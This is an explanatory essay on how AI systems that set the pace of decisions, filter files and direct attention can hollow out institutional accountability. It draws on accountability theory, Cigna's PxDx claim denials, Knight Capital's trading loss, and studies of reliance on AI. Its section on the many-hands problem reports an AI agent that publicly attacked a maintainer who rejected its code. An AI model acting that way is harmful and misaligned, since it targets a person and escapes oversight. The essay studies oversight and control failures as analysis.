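# How AI systems that set the pace of decisions, filter information and direct attention could erode institutional responsibility

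## What it means for an institution to answer for a decision

Institutional responsibility is an organisation's duty to explain its decisions, correct them and bear consequences for them. Public agencies, hospitals, banks and armies act through people, and identifiable people within them carry this duty. When an official refuses a benefit, a doctor orders a treatment or a commander approves a strike, the organisation can point to the person whose job it was to decide.

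Artificial intelligence (AI) systems now prepare many of these decisions. They score applicants, summarise files, sort queues and propose an answer, and a person then signs the decision. That person's title and formal duties often stay the same, but the systems change how fast cases arrive, which facts appear on the screen and which files anyone opens. Lawyers, political scientists, philosophers and psychologists disagree about whether someone in that position can still answer for the result. The worry is older than AI, and some of the best-documented cases involve simple automation, such as fixed rules and alarms.

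Suppose ten reviewers at a benefits office decide 480 applications for housing support in an eight-hour day. Each reviewer has 48 cases and ten minutes for each, with no breaks. She reads the file, checks income and rent against the rules, may phone the applicant, and grants or refuses the claim under her own name. A head of office supervises the ten reviewers, and applicants who are refused can appeal to a tribunal. Now suppose the office buys an AI system that reads every file first and recommends an outcome, while the rules, staff and tribunal stay the same.

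### Actor, forum and consequences

Much of the writing on accountability and AI starts from a definition by the political scientist Mark Bovens in *Analysing and Assessing Accountability*, a 2007 article about the European Union. Bovens defines accountability as a social relation between two parties, an actor and a forum. The actor is a person or organisation that owes an explanation, and the forum is whoever the actor owes it to, such as a superior, a court, a parliament, an audit office or even a journalist. The actor first informs the forum about its conduct and justifies it. The forum then questions the actor and finally passes judgment, after which the actor may face consequences.

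Bovens insists that accountability requires possible consequences, because without them an actor is only handing over information. The consequences don't have to occur, and they can include a fine, a resignation, a blocked decision or bad publicity. He avoids the word "sanctions" because ombudsmen in many countries cannot formally punish anyone but still get people redress.

Transparency alone is therefore not enough. If the benefits office put its scoring formula on a website but nobody had standing to ask about it, the office would be transparent but unaccountable. Accountability in this sense also comes after the decision. The tribunal hears the case months later and can only test reasons that somebody had at the time.

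Calling an institution accountable also requires saying to whom. *The Concept of Accountability in AI Ethics and Governance* (Lechterman, 2021) repeats an observation that the World Bank answers quite well to the governments that authorise it and badly to the people its decisions affect. The same could happen in the benefits office, where software that logs every click would make reviewers more accountable to their manager but could leave applicants with less of an explanation than before.

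Answerability, blame and legal liability are often confused, but each can exist without the others. Answerability is the duty to give reasons. *Towards Accountability in the Use of Artificial Intelligence for Public Administrations* (2021) describes it partly as the capacity and willingness to reveal the reasons behind a decision to a chosen counterpart. Blame is a judgment that someone caused harm by acting wrongly. Legal liability determines who must pay or accept a penalty, and it can fall on a party that did nothing wrong but has the money to compensate. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* warns that writers frequently confuse responsibility with liability and so overlook the other aspects of responsibility.

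The head of the benefits office may have to explain a refusal she never saw, which makes her answerable for it without being to blame. The American commission on the attacks of September 11, 2001 also separated explanation from blame. It interviewed hundreds of people and published a 567-page report, but wrote: "Our aim has not been to assign individual blame." In *Designing Responsibility*, the political theorist Dennis Thompson (2017) thinks this choice had a serious drawback, since an analysis that leaves out individual responsibility is a poor guide for the next official in the same job.

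### What a person needs in order to carry responsibility

A job description can assign a decision to someone, but she can answer for it only if she has the authority to decide, knowledge of the case, the power to change the outcome, and enough time to use them.

The list draws on several overlapping accounts. Thompson uses the traditional test, under which people are responsible for an outcome if their acts or omissions helped cause it and they did not act in ignorance or under compulsion. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues, 2024) turns a similar test into requirements for someone overseeing an AI system. She needs causal power, the ability to make a relevant difference to the system or its effects. A stop button that does not work gives her only a "pseudo-option". She also needs "epistemic access", enough knowledge of her situation to see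 the risk and know what would reduce it. Finally, she needs self-control, the ability to choose a course and follow it, which a sleep-deprived person may lack. On this account, meeting these three conditions makes her morally responsible. To be effective as well, she must want to do the job properly.

Authority comes in through another line of work. *Meaningful human control* (2021) adopts a rule from research on human-machine systems: a person's responsibility should not exceed her authority, and her authority should not exceed her ability. In symbols,

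responsibility ≤ authority ≤ ability.

A manager who has the final say over hiring but signs whatever the software recommends, without engaging with the candidates, has the authority to decide but lacks the ability. Ability includes having the necessary tools and enough time. For example, a driver whose self-driving car warns her only at the last second is still in charge, but she no longer has time to steer.

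Time is arguably part of knowledge and power rather than a separate condition. Sterz and colleagues treat time pressure that way, since a few seconds may be too short to understand a warning, and an override available for only a split second may be impossible to press. Counting time separately is still useful in practice, because an office can appear to meet every requirement on paper by giving a reviewer the complete file, a working "refuse" button and full legal authority, yet allow her only forty seconds to decide.

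*Don't blame me* (Faas, Uth and colleagues, 2026) tested how people's sense of responsibility changes when they have less power over a decision. The 274 participants watched videos from a simulated delivery drone that ran into ten critical situations. Each time, they saw six possible actions and had up to seven seconds to pick one or reject them all. A simulated AI greyed out unsafe actions, leaving six, four, two or one to choose from, depending on the participant's group. In the last round, every action led to a crash.

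Participants with a single option felt less responsible for the crash than everyone else. They also felt they had known less and had done less to cause it. Participants with two, four and six options did not differ significantly from one another, so having some choice mattered, not the number of options. Although participants with one option felt less responsible themselves, they did not hold the AI's developer more responsible.

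The study also complicates the case for keeping the human choice. Decisions were more accurate only in the one-option group, where the person had nothing left to decide, so that design would be the one to pick if the only aim were fewer crashes. The participants were lay people in a simulation, and the study measured how responsible they felt, which can differ from how responsible they were. But when an institution puts someone's name on a decision, it hopes, among other things, that the person will feel responsible for it.

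### Many hands, and four barriers in computing

The discussion so far has considered a single reviewer, but real decisions have many contributors. So many officials contribute to a government decision, in so many ways, that it is hard to ascribe moral responsibility to any of them. Thompson (1980) named this difficulty the problem of many hands in *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials*. The usual responses are to blame whoever is at the top or the organisation as a whole, but Thompson thinks both distort the idea of responsibility.

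Thompson defends personal responsibility instead, and in his later essay he examines the excuses officials give. One is "If I hadn't done it, someone else would have." This is often true in a large organisation, but if it excuses one person it excuses each of the others in turn, and then nobody is responsible for something that people plainly did. He therefore counts an act as a cause if it would have been necessary for the outcome in the absence of any other act sufficient to produce it. Ignorance excuses only when it is neither deliberate nor negligent. An official who says "I had no choice" usually means that she did not choose the range of options, but she is still responsible for picking among them.

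This recovers much of individual responsibility, but not all of it. Thompson concedes that the harm from an oil spill or a bank failure can exceed the sum of the individual faults. He proposes also looking at who could have redesigned the organisation and didn't. This matters for the benefits office, where one person sets the number of cases per day and another signs them.

In 1996, the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum applied the problem to computing and described four barriers to accountability. *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society* (Cooper, Laufer and colleagues, 2022), which she co-wrote, revisits these barriers in the context of machine learning and finds that all four remain.

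The first is again the problem of many hands. Companies build software in teams, use modules that other companies wrote, and run it on hardware that can fail independently. Machine learning adds the people who collected the data, trained a general model and adapted it for a narrower use. In the benefits office, the fault behind a wrongful refusal might lie with any of them, with the manager who bought the system, or with the reviewer.

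The second barrier is "bugs", errors that developers present as natural hazards no one could have avoided. Machine learning makes this excuse more plausible because statistical systems make errors even when they work as intended. Cooper and colleagues imagine a skin-cancer detector with an expected accuracy of 94%. Its developers can say that any wrong diagnosis is one of the errors they expected. At that rate, a system handling all 480 benefit cases would get about 29 wrong every day, and its vendor could call each error normal.

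The third barrier is the computer as scapegoat. People who have found the machine's part in an error tend to stop looking for the human part. Nissenbaum compared blaming a computer to blaming the bullet in a shooting, which played a causal role but had no intent. The last barrier is ownership without liability, where companies hold the rights to their software but use licence terms to disclaim responsibility for what it does.

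Researchers disagree about how permanent these barriers are. Cooper and colleagues call tracing harms through pre-trained components an addressable technical challenge, but Nguyen, Späthe and colleagues (2026) argue in *No One to Blame* that some arrangements of people, systems and institutions make accountability unachievable regardless of effort. They drew on 15 papers and 27 interviews with AI professionals, then applied their framework to OpenClaw, an open-source system for running AI agents, which are programs that carry out multi-step tasks with little supervision. An OpenClaw agent had submitted code to matplotlib, a widely used Python library. When a maintainer rejected the code, the agent wrote and published a personal attack on him. For more than a week, nobody could identify the person operating the agent, so in Bovens's terms, a public ready to ask questions had no actor to answer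 them.

The two positions are closer than they look. Nguyen and colleagues hold that accountability is impossible while the arrangement persists, but they accept that changing it can restore accountability. Requiring every agent to have a registered operator would be such a change.

### Tempo, visibility and attention

None of the four barriers describes what happens at the reviewer's desk. Three influences do.

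Decision tempo is the rate at which decisions must be made and the time each one gets. A fast tempo first reduces the time a reviewer has, and then what she knows, because she stops reading at page two. In extreme cases she also loses the power to stop the decision, because it takes effect before she can act. Nguyen and colleagues call this kind of failure "synchronic overload", in which the speed, scale or complexity of the system at a given moment exceeds what human oversight can handle.

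Information visibility concerns which facts, alternatives and reasons reach the decision-maker, the supervisor and the forum, so it mainly affects their knowledge. A reviewer who sees "high risk, refuse" but is not told that it rests on a missing payslip cannot judge the recommendation, or later explain the reason for it to a tribunal.

Attention-shaping means steering what people examine through ranking, alerts, defaults and requests for approval. A reviewer working down a sorted list may never reach some cases, even if the complete file for each is one click away. She doesn't know what is in those cases and, in practice, has no power over them. *Liable, but Not in Control?* (Wagner, 2019) describes an arrangement of this kind at Facebook, where an automated threshold based on the number of complaints seemed to determine which flagged posts a human moderator saw. The details are uncertain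 because the paper relies partly on anecdotal reports.

AI systems could erode institutional responsibility by setting the pace of decisions, filtering information or directing attention, without changing who has formal authority. Wagner gives the example of police officers who search air passengers whom an algorithm has flagged. The officers are free in theory to ignore a lead, but he thinks they are highly unlikely to do so, and they remain personally liable for mistakes. The problem is easy to miss largely because the organisation chart still shows a responsible person in the same position as before.

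### Erosion, and the reviewer in name only

Institutional responsibility erodes as the gap grows between the responsibility an institution assigns to a person and the responsibility that person can exercise. Suppose a housing case takes ten minutes to review properly, and an office increases its caseload to 960 a day while keeping the same ten reviewers. Each reviewer now answers for 96 decisions a day but can properly examine only 48 of them in an eight-hour day.

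The word "growing" matters in that definition because erosion is a change over time. An office whose staff stamped paper files unread in 1985 already had the distance, and an AI system that changed nothing there would not have eroded anything. The distance also varies in degree. *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation* (2018) offers a way to estimate how much of an outcome a person causes when she works with an automated system, on the premise that she has meaningful control only if she causes some part of the outcome. Who is responsible for the rest is a separate dispute. That responsibility may belong to nobody (a responsibility gap), fall on the person who signed (a moral crumple zone) or be lost in a procedure (an accountability sink).

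A nominal reviewer is formally assigned to check a decision but lacks the time, information or authority to change it. European data-protection law treats such token checks differently from real ones. Wagner calls this "quasi-automation", and his signs of it include little time per task, poor access to information and a human who almost never disagrees with the machine. The last sign is ambiguous, because a reviewer would also rarely disagree with a system that was rarely wrong.

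Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output over contrary evidence or one's own correct judgment, can have the same result. A reviewer with all four conditions in place may still rely on the recommendation instead of her own reading of the file. Sterz and colleagues point out that it is rational to turn to other work when a system is reliable, and that a long run without bad consequences can then teach people to be careless, so it would be unfair to blame laziness alone.

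Both ideas assume that a person reviews each output before it takes effect, but AI agents can act without that review. *A Technical Typology of AI Systems in Public Administration* (2026) warns that findings about chatbots, where a person can review every answer, do not apply to agents that act across several systems without a check at each step. None of the papers it reviewed studied such agents. In the benefits office, an agent could request bank records, write to applicants and close 480 cases overnight, before the ten reviewers arrived in the morning.

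## Decision tempo and the time left for judgment

If an AI agent closes 480 benefit cases overnight, the reviewers who arrive in the morning can only criticise decisions that have already taken effect. Norbert Wiener, the founder of cybernetics, described this problem in a 1960 *Science* article, *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*. He warned that a machine may work so much faster than its operators that their criticism of it "may be ineffective until long after it is relevant." People therefore could not count on staying in control of a machine just because they could correct it, as they often assumed. He gave the example of a driver who sees a wall ahead but hits it before she can react and stop.

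Wiener concluded that anyone who starts a process too fast to interrupt should first be sure that its purpose is the one they really want. He also thought that people's understanding of their machines should develop as fast as the machines' abilities.

A reviewer can run out of time in several ways. When volume is high, staff don't have enough hours for all the cases, even though no single case is urgent. A short deadline limits the time for one case, such as a trauma patient who may need a blood transfusion within minutes, even if she is the only patient that day. A system that acts at machine speed leaves no time for review, because it has acted before anyone notices. These problems often occur together, but they need different remedies. For example, hiring more doctors helps an insurer review a backlog of claims, but adding staff would not help with a program that makes a thousand trades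 a second.

### More cases than minutes

The ten reviewers in the benefits office have 4,800 minutes a day between them and spend them all on 480 cases, an average of ten minutes each. If the AI system prepares files so quickly that the office starts accepting 4,800 cases a day without hiring anyone, that average falls to one minute. In that minute a reviewer can read the recommendation and perhaps the first page of the file, but she cannot check the rent against the rules or phone the applicant.

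The general condition, as Naito (2026) writes it in *Flow-by-Flow*, is

V × L ≤ C,

where V is the number of outputs that need review in a given period, L is the time it takes to review one properly, and C is the total time the reviewers have. In the office, V × L is now 48,000 minutes and C is still 4,800. The reviewers can examine one file in ten properly, or they can give every file a tenth of the time it needs. The same sum applies wherever a few people approve a stream of machine proposals, including proposed strikes in a war.

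An office can survive a bad week like this because its staff can set files aside and return to them when volume falls. If volume stays above capacity, the office must either let the queue grow indefinitely or let reviewers sign files they have not examined. Once reviewers do that routinely, they are reviewers in name only, even though nobody decided to abolish review and their "refuse" buttons still work.

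Managers may not notice the change. Suppose the AI system again gets 6% of cases wrong, and a reviewer who examines a file properly catches 80% of the errors. With 480 cases a day, the reviewers catch 23 errors and miss 6. With 4,800 cases, the system makes 288 errors. If the reviewers examine one file in ten properly and simply sign the rest, they still catch 23 errors but miss 265. A manager who counts corrections would see the same number as before. Naito points out that institutions learn only from the errors they detect.

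Naito cites research on patent examiners which suggests that real reviewers respond to lost time in much this way. Examiners get fewer hours for each application when they are promoted. They then search less and grant more patents, and the patents they grant are less likely to be valid.

The inequality is a hypothesis that nobody has calibrated against real institutions. AI could also reduce L. If a good summary cut proper review to one minute, the ten reviewers could handle all 4,800 cases. Naito expects better models to help less than this, because people who check an accurate system tend to save time by checking less, and because every accepted output still needs a response, such as a letter or a treatment plan.

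### Cigna's 300,000 denials

The American health insurer Cigna has a review process called PxDx, short for "procedure to diagnosis", which uses simple automation, not AI. The patient's doctor sends Cigna a bill with one code for the test or treatment and another for the diagnosis. Software checks whether Cigna lists the test or treatment as medically necessary for that diagnosis. If so, Cigna pays automatically. Otherwise the claim goes to a medical director, a doctor employed by Cigna, to sign off on the denial.

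In March 2023, ProPublica and The Capitol Forum published an investigation based on internal documents and interviews with former staff. It reported that over two months in 2022, Cigna's doctors denied more than 300,000 claims through PxDx, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. Former employees said the doctors signed denials in batches without seeing patient records. One former doctor said, "It takes all of 10 seconds to do 50 at a time."

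At 1.2 seconds each, 300,000 denials take all the doctors combined 100 hours over the two months. At ten minutes each, they would take 50,000 hours, which is full-time work for about 156 doctors over the same period.

Cigna disputes much of this. In a July 2023 statement, it described PxDx as software that matches codes, "not artificial intelligence or an algorithm" (Cigna, 2023). It said the review happens after treatment, so nobody is refused care, and covers only about 50 low-cost tests and procedures. Denials through PxDx make up less than 1% of all its claims. On a web page about the process, Cigna adds that the software automatically approves 94% of the claims it checks and that doctors can resubmit a denied claim with a corrected code. According to Becker's *Cigna hits back on ProPublica report 'riddled with factual errors'*, the company also says that mismatched claims go to a physician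 for individual review in groups of no more than 50. A physician who spent 1.2 seconds on each claim would finish a group of 50 in one minute.

In the court case that followed, Cigna called the 1.2-second figure inaccurate. In the parties' *Joint Scheduling Report Pursuant to Rule 26(f)* (2025), Cigna says the doctors look at the procedure, the diagnosis code, the coverage policy and other basic information, and can then approve the denial.

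The number of denials limits how long each review could have taken, even if the 1.2-second average is wrong. According to a spreadsheet that ProPublica saw, one Cigna medical director denied 121,000 claims in the first two months of 2022. If she worked 40 eight-hour days and did nothing else, she had an average of 9.5 seconds for each. Former Cigna doctors confirmed that the figures were total denials, but Cigna did not answer detailed questions about them.

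Whether 9.5 seconds is too short depends on the doctor's task. Confirming that two codes don't match takes little time, but the software has already established that, so a doctor who only confirms it adds little besides a signature. Judging whether the patient needed the test requires reading the patient's record, which no one can do in 9.5 seconds.

One of the denied claims came from Nick van Terheyden, a physician whose own doctor had ordered a $350 vitamin D test because of bone pain. The test confirmed a deficiency, but Cigna refused to pay. He appealed, and a second Cigna doctor upheld the denial because his records showed no earlier deficiency. An independent reviewer overturned it seven months after the test. The second doctor appears to have looked at the records, so more time did not by itself prevent a denial that was later overturned.

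In July 2023, patients sued Cigna in federal court in California. According to Axios's *AI lawsuits spread to health*, the case raises the question of whether an algorithm can provide the individual review that state law requires. In its formal answer, Cigna (2025) denied that PxDx is an "algorithm" but admitted using it to determine whether some services were medically necessary.

In March 2025, Judge Dale Drozd let part of the case proceed. The patients' health plans required a medical director to decide medical necessity, and Drozd rejected Cigna's reading that an algorithm could decide "so long as a medical director pushes the button", according to Courthouse News' *Judge advances case over Cigna use of algorithms to deny health claims* (2025). At that stage he had to decide only whether the patients had stated a plausible claim. He dismissed their claim for the unpaid benefits because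 they had not identified plan terms that entitled them to the money.

By August 2026, two named plaintiffs remained and Cigna had handed over nearly 2.1 million pages of documents. In a *Joint Stipulation and [Proposed] Order to Extend Deadlines* (2026), the parties asked to move the plaintiffs' request for class-action status to 29 October 2026. The court's earlier schedule put the trial on 30 November 2027. No court had yet decided whether Cigna's reviews broke the law.

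### Forty-five minutes at Knight Capital

Cigna's doctors could in principle have stopped and opened a file, but the staff of Knight Capital, a large American stock-trading firm, faced a system that acted faster than they could follow. Like Cigna's system, it was ordinary automation, not AI. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) described what happened in an October 2013 order.

Before 1 August 2012, a Knight technician installed new code on seven of the eight servers that routed customers' orders, but missed the eighth. That server still held a function that Knight had stopped using years before, and a new type of order switched it on that day. The function could no longer detect when it had filled an order, so it kept sending more orders. In 45 minutes, while handling 212 small customer orders, the system made over 4 million trades in 154 stocks, and Knight lost more than $460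 million.

*Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) argues that staying in control requires a working loop of sensing, decision-making and intervention, and that control can fail when there is too little time to react. At Knight, all three parts of the loop broke down.

Knight failed to detect the problem before trading began. From about 8 a.m., its systems sent staff 97 automated emails that mentioned an error and named the old function. Knight had not designed these messages as alerts, and staff generally did not read them when they arrived. The market opened at 9:30, so the warning was available for almost an hour and a half before machine-speed trading began.

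Decision-making failed once the losses started. Engineers tried to find the fault while the system was still trading. They removed the new code from the seven servers where it worked correctly, which caused those servers to run the old function as well.

Knight was poorly equipped to intervene because it had no automatic control to block its orders once its financial exposure passed a set limit. Its main tool for monitoring positions sent no automatic alerts about that exposure and relied on a person watching a screen.

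Speed made the error expensive, but much of the responsibility lay in work that people had time to do carefully. Knight had no written procedure requiring a second technician to check the installation, and it had left unused code on live servers for years. The SEC fined the firm, not the technician, $12 million for inadequate controls. In this case an institution answered for a decision that no person had time to make, because the regulator examined what the firm's staff could have done beforehand.

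### How hurried people use a machine's advice

*Stuck on Suggestions* (Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues, 2026) tested how hurried experts weigh a machine's advice, which the records from Cigna and Knight do not show. The participants were 28 pathology professionals, 25 of them pathologists. They estimated the percentage of tumour cells in 20 images of tissue. Two weeks later they repeated the task with an AI system's estimate on the screen. In each round, half of the images came with a ten-second countdown. The AI system was highly accurate on about half of the images and made substantial errors on the rest.

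The researchers measured reliance on AI by how far people moved from their own earlier estimate towards the machine's:

reliance = |F − I| / (|F − A| + |F − I|).

Here I is the person's initial estimate, A is the AI system's estimate and F is the person's final estimate. A participant who first said 20%, saw the AI system suggest 40% and then answered 35% would have a reliance of 15 / (5 + 15), or 0.75. The measure runs from zero, if she ignored the advice, to one, if she adopted it completely. Average reliance was 0.48 without the countdown and 0.54 with it, a small but statistically significant difference.

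Automation bias was no more frequent under time pressure. Rosbach and colleagues counted a case when a participant's initial estimate was on the correct side of a 25% threshold that matters for genetic testing, but crossed to the wrong side after the participant saw a wrong AI estimate. This happened in 19 of 280 assessments with the countdown and 19 of 280 without it, about 7% in each condition. The errors in those cases were larger with the countdown, averaging 27.8 percentage points against 19.4 without it. The researchers did not test whether this difference, based on only 19 cases in each condition, was statistically significant.

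Their results also give some support to fast work with AI. Across all images, pathologists with both AI and a countdown were off by 12.2 points on average, slightly less than the 13.6 points for those with neither. Practice may explain part of the improvement, because everyone did the unaided round first. The researchers note that time pressure in a real laboratory usually comes from the number of cases rather than a clock on the screen.

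Earlier studies differ on how time pressure affects people's reliance on automation. Rosbach and colleagues cite work by Rice and colleagues from 2008 in which people depended more on automation when time was short, and work by Rieger and Manzey from 2022 in which they depended on it less. *To Recommend or Not to Recommend* (Mastrianni, Kim and colleagues, 2025) describes two further experiments that seem to conflict. Rastogi and colleagues found that people with more time were better at moving away from a wrong AI prediction, while Cao and colleagues found that they were more likely to accept the AI system's recommendation.

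Rastogi's participants saw the prediction at the start, while Cao's first made their own decision. In both experiments, hurried people tended to stay with whatever came first. This would also fit the pathologists, who saw the AI estimate on the screen while making their second assessment. If this explanation is right, an office that puts the recommendation at the top of every file and then cuts the time per file will get more agreement with the machine. If reviewers had to record their own view first, the same cut could make them ignore correct advice.

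Advice can also help people who cannot take more time to decide. Mastrianni and colleagues gave 35 surgeons, physicians and other clinicians limited time to make decisions about 12 simulated trauma patients. The clinicians were more likely to decide correctly with AI-generated information and recommendations than with no AI support, even though some recommendations were wrong. The experiment did not include an unhurried group, so it could not measure the effect of the deadline itself.

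### Accountability elasticity

Stanford Law School's *AI and the Accountability Lag* describes a widening gap between how fast AI expands consequential action and how fast institutions can govern it. The gap arises because another automated decision costs almost nothing, while each disputed decision needs a person to look at the particular case. The paper proposes a measure called accountability elasticity, which is how far an institution's ability to explain its decisions, intervene, hear challenges and correct mistakes keeps up as its systems handle more work.

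The article gives no formula, but economists usually calculate an elasticity as one percentage change divided by another. If the benefits office goes from 480 to 4,800 cases a day, its output grows by 900%. Doubling its reviewers to 20 increases its review capacity by 100%, so the elasticity of review is 100/900, or about 0.11, and each case gets two minutes of review. An elasticity of one would require 100 reviewers.

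Instead of a calculation, Stanford Law School suggests imagining that an institution used its AI system a hundred times as much, then asking who would review the additional decisions, who could stop the system, and who would investigate a failure and answer to the person affected. These questions are useful because capacity can grow in one place but not another. The benefits office could hire 90 reviewers while the tribunal kept the same few judges, so an applicant with a good case would wait years for a hearing. Outsiders could check this more easily if institutions published how long they spend building and how long they spend checking a system.

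An elasticity of one only preserves the level of review an institution had before, which may have been poor. Some decisions may also need less, since few people will demand an individual explanation for an automatic approval. The measure is more useful as a warning about growth than as a standard for good review.

### Buying time back

The most direct remedy for high volume is to tie staffing to it. For the benefits office, that means one reviewer for every 48 cases a day. Alan Muney, the architect of Cigna's PxDx system, told ProPublica that making doctors review each denial manually would be an "administrative hassle" and would require many more medical directors. His concern about cost is reasonable, since former executives said that processing a denial the ordinary way could cost a few hundred dollars, about as much as many of the tests under review. Before PxDx, Cigna often found it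 cheaper to pay small claims than to review them. Slow review therefore protected patients unintentionally, and automation removed that protection by making denials cheap.

Hiring may also fall behind if cases keep multiplying. Naito shows that when review work grows by a constant percentage each year and capacity grows by a constant amount, the work eventually exceeds capacity. If work grows by 30% a year and capacity otherwise stays fixed, doubling the staff delays this by only 2.6 years. Naito therefore proposes limiting the work that enters review. The argument applies to fields such as patents and court filings, where anyone can submit and AI makes submissions easy to produce. Japan's patent office received 82,188 applications in December 2025, about 2.7 times as many as the month before. An insurer has more control because it chooses which procedures to put on its list.

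A minimum review time is another way to limit volume. If the software blocks a signature until a file has been open for ten minutes, one reviewer can sign at most 48 files in an eight-hour day. Her manager then has to hire more people or accept a queue. The rule does not ensure that she uses the ten minutes well, and there is some evidence that longer deliberation does not always help.

Johnson (2026), in *Raising the Stakes*, asked 52 members of the public to diagnose an invented disease in pictures of virtual creatures, with advice from an AI system that was wrong in 12 of 40 cases. Some participants had a larger bonus at risk and read that the disease was life-threatening. They took longer to decide than the others but followed wrong advice more often. In the low-stakes group, people who took longer were more likely to keep their own correct judgment when the AI disagreed. In the high-stakes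 group, this link disappeared. This suggests that anxious reviewers may use extra time to persuade themselves that the AI is right, but the experiment does not show what a compulsory minimum time would do, because participants chose how long to take.

Mandatory pauses are meant to change how people use the time they have. For example, a system can withhold its recommendation until the reviewer has entered a provisional decision. Mastrianni and colleagues report that this can make people less likely to accept AI advice, but that it does so whether the advice is right or wrong, and that users find such systems less useful. People can also get into the habit of clicking through pauses that come too often.

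Systems that act at machine speed need limits that take effect without waiting for a person. Stock exchanges have used automatic halts (circuit breakers) for decades. In the United States, a 7% fall in the S&P 500 index stops trading for 15 minutes, which gives investors time to find out what is happening. A halt can also cause the rush to sell that it was meant to prevent. In January 2016, China introduced a rule that a 5% fall would pause trading and a 7% fall would end it for the day. The market hit both limits on two of the first four trading days, as investors hurried to sell before trading stopped. The regulator suspended the rule within the week.

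Market-wide halts also react to prices, not to the troubles of one firm. Knight needed a kill switch, a control that cuts off a single system. A kill switch alone might not have saved the firm, because its engineers did not at first understand what was wrong. Knight lost an average of about $10 million a minute over the 45 minutes they spent looking for the cause. A limit that automatically rejected orders beyond a set amount of capital would not have required them to diagnose the problem first. The SEC already required brokers to have such controls and found that Knight's were inadequate.

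A kill switch works only if stopping is safe. A trading firm that stops sending orders loses some business, but a benefits office that shuts down its payment system leaves people without rent money. An institution like the benefits office needs a slower manual process to fall back on, with staff who still know how to run it.

Bokkasam and Durgalakshmi (2026), in *Governing at Machine Speed*, take automatic limits furthest. They cite a security report in which attackers who used AI moved from one computer to others within a network in 27 seconds. A person can't read an alert, assess it, get approval and cut off access in that time. They propose software that would check every action an AI system takes against the organisation's rules and permit, modify or block it in under a tenth of a second. It would pass ambiguous cases to a person. The design is conceptual and nobody has tested it in use.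 It would bring back the volume problem if many cases were ambiguous. At 4,800 actions a day, passing on 10% would fill the working day of ten reviewers who each spend ten minutes per case.

### The cost of waiting

All of these remedies except automated enforcement make some decisions slower, and delay also harms people. Suppose the benefits office requires ten minutes per case and hires no more reviewers while 4,800 applications arrive each day. The queue grows by 4,320 cases a day and reaches 21,600 after a five-day week, which would take the reviewers 45 working days to clear. A family that applied on Friday would wait nine weeks for a decision that an AI system could have made, probably correctly, in seconds. The harm from waiting is more obvious in an emergency department, where Mastrianni and colleagues warn that techniques for slowing doctors down involve trade-offs.

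This is a strong objection to slowing every decision equally, but institutions can instead decide quickly where a mistake does little harm or is easy to reverse, and keep human time for the other decisions. The benefits office could let software grant clear cases immediately and give reviewers only the proposed refusals. If 90% of cases were clear grants, 480 would remain each day, exactly the number ten reviewers can handle.

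PxDx already works partly like this, since Cigna pays matching claims without a doctor's review. If its 94% figure held during the two months ProPublica examined, the 300,000 denials came alongside at least 4.7 million automatic payments. The controversy is about the denials, but fast approvals also cost money when they are mistaken, and Muney argues that everyone gains when insurers refuse unnecessary care. Still, an organisation can usually absorb a $350 mistake more easily than a patient can.

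### Deciding in advance

A different objection is that speed may only move responsibility to the people who wrote the rules in advance, rather than remove it. Those people had time to think, even if the person who signs each case does not.

Cigna's list shows how this can happen. In 2014, its officials considered adding a test for nerve damage to the list. According to a presentation that ProPublica obtained, they estimated that the change would lead to more than 17,800 additional denials a year and save about $2.4 million. They also acknowledged that it would "create a negative customer experience", but Cigna added the test. On this view, the important decision about each of those patients was the one made in 2014, because the officials had the facts and could have chosen otherwise, unlike a doctor with a few seconds per claim.

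Chin and colleagues argue that control exists at different levels, so losing it at a lower level need not mean losing it at a higher one. The SEC took a similar approach to Knight Capital when it examined the firm's procedures. Wiener's advice to be sure of the purpose before starting the machine also assumes that someone can be responsible in advance.

This answer has two problems. First, Cigna's denial letters carried a medical director's signature, so a patient who wanted to know who had decided would have looked for the wrong person. Second, the people who write a rule cannot foresee every case. The officials who decide when a vitamin D test is necessary don't know that a particular patient has aching bones and a doctor with a good hunch about the cause. Case-by-case review is meant to catch what the rule missed, but it disappears when reviewers run out of time.

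If the rule decides the cases, the people who wrote it need some of what a reviewer needs, including the authority to change it and knowledge of how it is working. Much of that knowledge would have to come from people who complain. Cigna estimated that only 5% of people would appeal a PxDx denial. At that rate, 300,000 denials would produce about 15,000 appeals, and the rule's writers would learn nothing from the other 285,000.

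## Information visibility and who can see what

A reviewer with an hour for each file can still decide badly if she never sees the page that matters. Other people later see different information from what she saw. Her supervisor mostly sees totals, such as the number of closed cases and the share of refusals. The forum, which may be a tribunal or the applicant, sees a letter and whatever records the organisation kept and is willing to hand over.

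Suppose an applicant sends the benefits office 40 pages, and page 31 is a letter from her landlord raising the rent. The AI system's summary leaves out the letter, so the reviewer works from the old rent and refuses the claim. The head of the office spot-checks the case, compares the refusal with the summary and finds that they agree. If the case reaches the tribunal, the office sends it the same two documents. The applicant knows about the letter but doesn't know that the reviewer never saw it, so she may assume that the office read it and decided it didn't count.

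### What a reader cannot learn from a summary

An AI system can limit what a reviewer sees of a file by filtering, scoring or summarising it. Filtering removes documents before anyone reads them. The reviewer still sees the rest in their original words, but she may not know that anything is missing. Scoring replaces the file with a number and omits the reasons, so she can't tell whether a 17 out of 20 came from a recent eviction or a clerical error. Summarising keeps some of the reasons, but omissions are harder to notice because a fluent paragraph looks complete.

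Reading the summary more carefully does not help. Write s(F) for the summary that a system produces from a file F. Let F₁ be the applicant's file, and let F₂ be the same file without the landlord's letter. If

s(F₁) = s(F₂),

then someone who reads only the summary has exactly the same evidence in both cases, and no basis for deciding them differently. An invented fact is easier to catch. If the summary mentions a debt, the reviewer can search the file for it and find nothing, but an omission gives her nothing to search for.

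An official who decides cases from AI summaries needs another source of information, such as the original file or a phone call to the applicant. A manager can also compare a sample of summaries with the original files, but small samples often miss errors. If the system drops an important fact from 2% of files, a manager who checks 20 of them has a 33% chance of finding at least one such case. Checking 100 raises the chance to 87%.

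Without a summary, a social worker might not read a care file at all. Care records often span decades, as Rickman (2025) points out in *Evaluating gender bias in large language models in long-term care*, and people have come to avoidable harm because workers did not know what was in them. A summary that leaves out one fact in fifty may still tell a busy social worker more than she would have found by herself. Omissions are a bigger problem when they follow a pattern, because the same kind of person then loses out each time.

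### The same notes with the gender changed

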